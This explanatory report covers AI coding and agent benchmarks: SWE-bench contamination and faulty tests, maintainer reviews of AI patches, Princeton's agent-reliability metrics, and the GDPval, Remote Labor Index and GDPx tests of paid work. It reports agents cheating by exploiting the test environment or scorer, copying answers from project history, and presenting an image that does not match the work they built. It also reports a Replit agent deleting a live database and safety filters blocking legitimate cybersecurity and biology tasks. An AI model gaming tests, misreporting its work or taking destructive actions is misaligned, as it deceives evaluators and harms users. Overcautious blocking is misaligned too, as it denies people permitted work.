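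To check more widely whether models remembered the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to draw out details. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and in the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the fix away. All three models knew some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of an issue and the exact code change when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 received a hint that gave away much of a fix, which was to stop a login when the username was missing, but its patch also included the original fix's check for a missing password, which the hint hadn't mentioned.

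These examples show that the models were trained on at least some of the problems. They don't show how much memorization raised the scores, because OpenAI didn't publish how many problems each model had memorized. In 2023 the effect seemed small. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of that year and found that most models solved similar shares of both (Claude 2, when given the right files, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones). Since then people have discussed the benchmark widely online, so later models have had more chances to learn the answers.

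### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published in 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, many of which would take a professional hours or days to solve. Scale AI published 731 of the problems and kept the rest private, including a set from commercial software. OpenAI ran its memory check on the new benchmark and found fewer and milder cases of memorization. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

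Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original codebase, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

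These are shares of all 731 tasks, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, not 59.4%. On this evidence, the replacement had nearly twice the rate of faults, although the two audits chose their problems in different ways.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed. By the engineers' count, only 482 of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since they were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the public tasks. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that the developers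 of one Chinese model altered the official test environment to hide those records, which is sensible but means their score comes from a slightly different test.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it both competes on these benchmarks and audits them. It decided what to check, when to check it and what to publish, and it could gain by discrediting a test on which a rival was ahead. However, it was criticising a benchmark that it had created itself, it reported contamination in its own model, and it admitted that its first replacement was a mistake. There is also some independent support from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit described on the forum LessWrong, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

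The greater problem is that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's verdicts. In 2024 the company released its reviewers' ratings for every task they screened. For the 2026 audits, it published its findings but not the labels for each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even a patch that passes fair tests may be unfit to merge. Maintainers also care about documentation, the project's conventions and whether the next programmer will understand the code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has twice compared maintainers' standards with those of the tests.

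In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its patches passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. The researchers closely reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes on average, whereas the tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. But METR's own staff judged the patches, and four passing patches is a very small sample.

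For the second study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written which patch. A maintainer might still have remembered an old patch or recognised an AI model's style.

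The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the project had accepted all of them in the past. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate an AI model could be expected to reach, and divides each model's rate by it. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. A patch that failed the automatic tests counts as a rejection.

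After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic scorer did, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, others damaged other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported fault at all, so the tests for those faults must have been too weak. GPT-5's patches had more style and convention problems than those of Anthropic's models.

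METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24-point gap, which is too small because it treats the 68% as exact. With 47 patches, the margin of error on that figure is about 13 points either way. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of this range and about 30 at the high end. The study also depends on the judgment of very few people. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, where two maintainers shared the work, and 43 points for pytest, where one person judged all the patches.

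The maintainers also looked at 31 patches for 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This finding and OpenAI's audit may both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the sample was small and not random, and a model can write a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also bad.

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after maintainers object to it, and better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rate may be higher for the models of late 2026. The study also does not establish that real progress is slower than the benchmark suggests. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference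 was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. There is much stronger evidence that the automatic score overestimates how many issues an agent can resolve without help.

### What would make a coding test more trustworthy

Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for models to learn the answers, but it also stops outsiders from finding bad tests. Private tests that companies write for themselves are the least open. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on a benchmark called Expert-SWE, but did not publish what the tasks were, how it had checked them or how any competitor's model performed.

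Another way to stop models from answering from memory is to use fresh tasks, taken from issues that programmers resolved after a model's training ended. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that anyone could keep adding such tasks with little human work. But without human checks, the new tasks will have the same kinds of faulty tests as the old ones, and checking takes a lot of work. The 2024 screening took about 5,100 individual reviews to produce 500 problems, or about ten for each problem kept. Replacing tasks regularly also makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

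*SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses a few long tasks, and reviewers tried to break its tests. Agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts by exploiting the test environment or the scorer. The best agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks. However, with only 20 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 points, and an average attempt uses 27 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

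Jatin Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", whatever tasks a benchmark uses. Anyone who publishes a score would also publish what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what checks they made for leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a second score for that part. He wants companies to do the same for their internal tests. He observes that OpenAI and Anthropic still publish their coding scores, with footnotes about memorisation.

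Such a trail takes a lot of work. OpenAI's second audit needed about 1,400 individual reviews by engineers. Publishing the hidden requirements also reveals part of the answers, so an audit can contaminate the benchmark it was meant to repair. And the second score can rise without any change in the model. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 Verified problems (80%), including 30 of the 82 faulty ones. On the cleaned set it scores 370 out of 418, or 88.5%. Part of that rise occurs because the auditors reviewed only problems that a model tended to fail. Still, labels for each task would let anyone recalculate old scores and challenge individual verdicts, which nobody can do with only a percentage.

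For companies choosing a coding tool, Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends using public scores only to rule out weak models, then trying the rest on five to ten tasks from the company's own work. The models are unlikely to have seen those tasks, and the people who will maintain the code judge the patches. However, ten tasks are only enough to distinguish models that differ a great deal.

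## Average success and dependable behaviour: the Princeton study of agents

A company may have good reason to prefer one of two agents even if both succeed 90% of the time. Suppose they handle refund requests for an airline. The first agent always gets 90 out of 100 kinds of request right and always gets the other ten wrong. The second has a 90% chance of success with every kind of request, so it may fail today at something it did correctly yesterday.

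The airline can plan around the first agent. After some trials, it knows which ten kinds of request to send to its staff, and its engineers know what to repair. It can't plan around the second agent, because any request may go wrong and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. However, a second attempt will usually correct the second agent's mistakes, if somebody notices them. A programmer who can run tests on an agent's work might therefore prefer the second agent, but an airline has no such tests to alert it when it wrongly refuses a claim.

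### Success in every run

The measure pass^k, the chance of success in all of k runs, separates the two agents. It comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of customer-service agents that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. If p is the agent's success rate on a given task, then

pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

The first agent's pass^8 is 90%, the same as its average, because it never fails at the tasks it can do. The second agent's is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A third agent might always succeed on half of the tasks and succeed 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or about 58%. An average of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

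Developers also use pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, which rises with k while pass^k falls. The second agent's pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, but this helps only if the user can pick out a correct answer instead of having to act on the first. A stricter threshold for the average does not remove the ambiguity either. METR's estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, rather than 50%, are compatible with either pattern of failure.

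In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a blog post by the data company Toloka, most of the models tested scored 11 to 23 points lower when they had to pass all five runs than on a single attempt. Because this figure comes from a vendor's blog, it deserves less weight than a published study.

In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer who has a history, a goal and a manner of speaking. It can look up bookings or orders, change them and issue refunds, and it has to follow the company's written policy. The scorer compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. For example, the agent succeeds if it moved the right passenger to the right flight and changed nothing else. The customer's messages can also differ from run to run, which may cause some of the inconsistency that τ-bench detects.

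### How the study measured reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures more than repeated success. The Princeton University team surveyed safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries, and found four recurring concerns: consistency (behaving the same way each time), robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (recognising when failure is likely) and safety (limiting the damage when something fails). They divided these into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

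The researchers used two benchmarks. They took 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out the other 24 of the original 50 because another team had found errors in them. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored one, apart from small differences in format. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any remaining variation would come from causes such as rounding.

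**Consistency.** The first of the four consistency metrics, outcome consistency, uses the share of runs p that succeed on each task:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

For pass-or-fail results, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, and it is largest at p = 0.5. A task's consistency score is 1 minus the ratio of the variance to that maximum. The score is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. It is also 1 at p = 0, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the results split three to two. Some sets of five runs are more uniform by chance than the agent's true pass rate would suggest, so an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

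The first version of the paper contained a mistake in this metric, which four readers spotted independently. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula scored a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. The scores of 30% to 75% that the team first announced were therefore the share of tasks with five identical results. The figures below use the corrected formula.

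Two more metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different runs. For example, an agent might look up the customer, look up the booking, change the flight and send a message in one run, then do the first two steps in the opposite order in another. The distributional metric compares how often each type of action occurs, so it gives these runs a perfect score of 1. The sequential metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of steps into the other, and divides by the length of the longer list. These runs differ by two changes out of four steps, so the score is 0.5. The fourth metric, resource consistency, measures how much the cost and time of the runs vary. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

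Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. For fault robustness, the researchers made tools time out or return errors. For environment robustness, they changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For prompt robustness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos.

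**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its result, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely these numbers match the actual success rate. The researchers grouped the tasks by stated confidence and found the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtracted the result from 1. An agent that always states 90% confidence and succeeds 55% of the time has a calibration of 0.65.

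A user needs more than good calibration to know which results to check. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 out of 100 tasks. One gives a confidence of 70% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 failures. The other gives 95% for every success and 30% for every failure. Its calibration is only 0.875, but the airline could catch all the mistakes by sending every result below 50% to a person. The discrimination metric measures this difference as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first agent, which is no better than chance, and 1 for the second.

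The third metric, the Brier score, combines both qualities. With c for the stated confidence as a fraction and y for the result (1 for success, 0 for failure),

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

It is 0.79 for the agent that always gives 70% and 0.97 for the other one.

**Safety.** GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to check a customer's identity. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity covers only the tasks with violations. Each gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation, and the score is 1 minus the average weight, so a high score means mild harm.

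### One overall score, without safety

Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics within each dimension into a single score. Consistency is the average of outcome consistency, resource consistency and the mean of the two metrics for the agent's steps. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the three dimension scores.

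The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The researchers leave it out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that does the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks still has a safety score of 0.99, and if safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, those disasters would lower that score by only 0.0025. The researchers recommend treating safety as a condition that an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores. But 26 tasks with five runs each cannot establish that harmful actions are rare, since an agent that takes one in 1% of runs has about a 27% chance of completing all 130 runs without any.

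### Large gains in accuracy, smaller gains in reliability

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, though they acknowledge that task difficulty or the testing method could also explain the difference.

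Princeton University's tracker gives the scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the least and most accurate agents and shows the range across all 15.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
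| Same types of action | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43–0.84 |
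| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency remained modest, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task, which makes them vary more between runs. Every agent repeated the same types of action more consistently than it repeated their order. Costs varied most on GAIA, especially on its harder questions, where Google's models and many of Anthropic's took many more steps.

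Most agents coped almost perfectly with faults, but the test was fairly mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before returning an error. If the code worked that way, agents would have seen an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The paper also warns that its changes to the environment cover a small part of what agents meet in real use.

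Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas on the web a small misreading can send the agent on a different search. But some of the drop may have occurred because the rewording changed the questions. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and one of its "equivalent" versions names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other versions may have lost details that the agent needed.

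Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, the only model with that tendency. On τ-bench, all the agents were badly overconfident. Discrimination on τ-bench improved in some newer models, but for most of them, keeping only the results with the highest confidence would have worked no better than picking results at random. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

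Safety also improved, with the newest models breaking fewer rules. Most violations were mild or moderate, and the most common kind was wrong charges and refunds. The paper also argues that its metrics could have given warning of well-known failures, such as when an agent from the software firm Replit deleted a company's live database. The researchers made this judgement in hindsight and did not run their tests on the systems involved.

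### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The claim depends on metrics that are meant to be independent of accuracy, and some of them are not. The clearest case is in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's table for GAIA alone. The weakest agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and the strongest 79.2%, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the highest in the table. The weak agent earned much of its score by failing the same questions every time. With five runs per task, accuracy a and outcome consistency C together determine how often two runs of the same task both succeed:

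share of pairs that both succeed = a − 5(1 − C)/16

This gives 74.2% for the strong agent and 7.9% for the weak one. After one success, another run of the same task would succeed about 94% of the time for the strong agent and about 60% of the time for the weak one. Most users would call that a large difference in reliability, but the consistency score does not reflect it. Consistency can even fall when an agent that almost always failed begins to succeed some of the time.

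Predictability scores can rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at judging when it is right. An agent that claimed 100% confidence in every result would have calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy, and a discrimination score of 0.5. At 80% accuracy, those scores would be 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50. The most accurate agent in the study scored 0.80, 0.81 and 0.54, so its stated confidence was only slightly more informative than claiming certainty every time.

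From the least to the most accurate agent, consistency and robustness each rise by 0.05, while predictability rises by 0.38. Most of the gain in overall "reliability" therefore comes from predictability, the one dimension that rises automatically with accuracy. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, although 10 more points of accuracy correspond to only 2.6 more points of reliability. On GAIA the correlation is weaker, about 0.76, and an agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same overall reliability score (0.82) as one with 76.2%.

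The equal weights are also a choice. Outcome consistency, which a customer would notice first, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The order and type of the agent's actions count for just as much, although they matter mainly to auditors and may be irrelevant in creative work. Robustness makes up a third, and most agents are already close to the maximum, so the overall score will rise slowly even if the other metrics improve quickly. The separate metrics are therefore better evidence than the overall score. The strongest findings are that discrimination is poor even in the most accurate agents and that models which can solve a task still fail it on some runs.

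In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan name three ways they could be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments. Another is that reliability may be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

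The third possibility is that accuracy will become so high that the pattern of failures no longer matters. The Princeton researchers think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. Much lower accuracy is enough when a person reviews the work, which helps to explain why programmers adopted coding assistants early. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unsuitable for working without a person to check it.

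The testing method raises other doubts. The study used only two benchmarks, and one of them had just 26 tasks, so an accuracy of 80% on it has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers also could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so they ran those models at their makers' default settings and the others at zero. The zero setting may have made older and smaller models look more consistent, and so made progress look slower than it was.

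The study also ran each benchmark with only one harness. *HAL*, the same group's general leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another test, CORE-Bench, in a harness that uses Anthropic's Claude Code. Changing the harness could affect reliability just as much. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked both routes for the final version.

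The quality of the answer key affected some metrics more than others. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, accuracy and predictability were clearly better on the sound tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. If the stored answer is wrong, an agent that solves the task with justified confidence looks overconfident.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the results followed the same pattern. According to Princeton University, all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly, so it does not show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed since May 2026.

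Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), specialists in reliability engineering, cite the study in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* to support the view that measures of capability cannot establish dependable behaviour, but they set a stricter standard. Their field defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their metrics do not meet this standard. They argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or which requests it will receive, and that measurement has to begin before those questions are settled.

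Pan and colleagues also count stopping or asking a person as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. In the Princeton test, the agent reports its confidence only after the task is over, when a doubtful refund has already gone out. Pan and colleagues also consider the evidence out of date once the system changes, so an airline that updated its model, rewrote its refund policy or replaced its booking software would have to test the affected parts again.

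## Tests built from paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx

A program can score an airline refund because only one final state of the database is correct. Most paid work has no single correct result. Two good lawyers will write different briefs, and a client might accept either. Three recent tests try to measure how well AI does such work, and their results differ widely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the top scores in February. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best agent produced acceptable work for 4% of projects. In November the best score on a newer test, GDPx, was 12%.

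### GDPval: which deliverable do experts prefer?

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. The company chose occupations in which at least 60% of the work is not physical. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and based them on real work products such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote. The model receives the customer's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and returns a spreadsheet.

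Other experts then compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge the AI's to be better, as good or worse. The usual summary figure is

score = (wins + ties) / all comparisons

This score is not the share of work that a model can do. If a model is exactly as good as the professionals and the experts call a fifth of the comparisons ties, it wins 40%, ties 20% and loses 40%. Wins and ties both count, so it scores 60%. The score that indicates equality therefore depends on how often the experts declare a tie.

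In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying on about half of the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. OpenAI has an interest in how the test ranks its own products, but it published these results even though they put a competitor first. The 74% in February was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%.

Experts may partly reward good presentation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the deliverable was a PowerPoint file but only 14% when it was plain text. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the judges. The difference might also come from the tasks, since people who want slides ask for different things than people who want an email. The experts also often disagreed with one another, with agreement at 71% according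 to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a business site's summary of the GDPx report.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results on GDPval v2, which uses longer tasks from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check that gain because GDPval v2 is internal to OpenAI, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the original GDPval because the tasks are different.

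### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses projects that clients had already paid for. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These 240 cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and are mostly visual or audio work, such as architecture, product design, animation and music. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost about $600, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

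An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. For a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the only file was a recording of the voiceover. Three evaluators then decide whether the result satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". They use the freelancer's version as the reference, so unlike GDPval's experts, they know which version a person made.

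Scale AI reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree on 94% of them.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failed projects to be of poor quality, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Scale AI publishes no margin of error for these scores, but for 15.8% of 240 projects it is about 4.6 points either way, so the improvement since launch is much too large to be chance. The gap between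 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects.

The harness also changed. In the first round, agents had a $30 budget per project, and Brand and Burnham report that they had a one-hour time limit and little relevant software on the test machines. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a $50 budget, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticises each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revises it. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better set-up. More time and software probably account for only part of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored about 4%.

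Because human judging is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's threshold until the agent's average acceptance rate for four older models matched the human one, then used the agent to judge two new models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To judge a building design, an evaluator has to open the 3D file and look around, which agents do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its own crude 3D model.

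The RLI's makers have interests too. Scale AI's business depends on AI development. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, advises Elon Musk's xAI. The freelancers received $41 on average for an old work sample, which gave them little reason to reconstruct the brief carefully.

### GDPx: long tasks in a simulated workplace

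SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report from a Turkish technology site, says that 14 start-ups supplied the tasks. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, trading, software, finance, law and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. SemiAnalysis left out fields such as government and insurance because it expects AI companies to earn their first large revenues elsewhere.

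Each task takes place in a simulated workplace and has a default limit of eight hours. In a finance task that Under30CEO describes, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. Where possible, each model runs in its developer's own harness. A model's score is its average over three attempts at every task, with fields weighted equally.

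| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5's 12% is its average score across the eleven fields. Some fields award partial credit, as Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* notes, so news reports that Opus 5.5 had completed 12% of the tasks were not quite right. The fields are weighted equally, so its zeros in law and finance lower its average to 12%, from 14.7% (12 × 11/9) over the other nine fields.

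The start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to the companies whose models GDPx ranks. They gain if current models fail, since developers then have a reason to buy more data. They may also have sold similar tasks to only some of the developers. SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks on the first try, which guards against careless tasks but not against either problem.

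### Why the scores are so far apart

There is only weak evidence that the length of the work explains the difference in scores. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a test with tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. In February the top scores were 30% on APEX-Agents, where tasks take people about two hours; 74% on GDPval, where they take seven hours; and 4% on the RLI, where they take 29 hours. If length were the main factor, agents would have done best on APEX-Agents. Within the RLI, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents could finish some digital art or code in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

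The kind of output matters more. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well. RLI projects require 3D models, video and sound, often made with professional software. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the test's Linux machines, so agents have to use free substitutes. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a person's, so the scoring rule can explain only part of the 70-point gap between them.

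Agents also do worse when they have to find the information themselves. GDPval supplies the necessary files, although more than half of its tasks require web research too. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant documents with duplicates and unrelated projects, and GDPx includes thousands of files. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for supplying the context, since gathering it is a large part of most jobs. But freelancers often start with only a brief and a few files, so the RLI's tidy folders are fairly realistic.

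Refusals lower some models' scores on tasks they may be able to do. AI companies add safety filters to their models to block requests that look dangerous, but these can also block legitimate tasks in cybersecurity or biology. According to SemiAnalysis, this lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra would have come first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment had been excluded. SemiAnalysis attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. If a filter blocks all of a model's work in a field where it would otherwise score 25%, its overall score falls by 2.3 points, nearly the gap between first and third place. The lower score is right for customers who will have the same filters, but it underestimates what the model could do without them.

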